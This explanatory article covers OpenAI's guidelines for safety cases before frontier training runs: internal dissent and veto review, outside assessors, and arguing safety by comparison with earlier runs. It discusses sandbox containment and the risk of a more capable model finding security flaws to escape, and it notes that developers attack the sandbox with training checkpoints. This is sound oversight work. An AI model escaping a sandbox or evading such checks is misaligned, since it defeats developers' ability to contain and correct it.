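On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning. The company said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run continues. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

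The documentation covers the training, the sandbox and the monitoring. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese account of the guidelines, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, and the training team must reply. Senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

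This resembles FDA approval in that the developer must make its case before proceeding, but the people with the veto work for the developer. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases and given four outside organizations access to some internal resources to assess its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of Altman's pledge to treat them like employees. Apollo can publish unfavorable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

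#### Comparison inside a safety case

A safety case may also rest on comparison. The company in the example could argue that its new run is safe because it uses the same sandbox as the last run, when no model escaped. Equivalence to the predicate is the conclusion of a 510(k) review, but it would be only one step in a safety case. The company would also have to show that the earlier run was acceptably safe and that the differences since then do not matter. A critic could reply that the new model is better at finding security flaws, so the earlier run is weak evidence that the sandbox will contain it.

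OpenAI's guidelines deal with this by recommending that developers attack the sandbox with versions of the model saved during training, so the results are evidence about the new model. Other evidence, such as a check of training tasks that have not changed, is easier to reuse.

As in a chain of predicates, small increases in risk can add up from one safety case to the next unless the company compares the total risk with the same limit each time.

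A mistake in an early case can also affect every later case that relies on it. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all related training runs when a new problem may invalidate a safety case. Such a plan can work only if the company records which cases depend on the same evidence.
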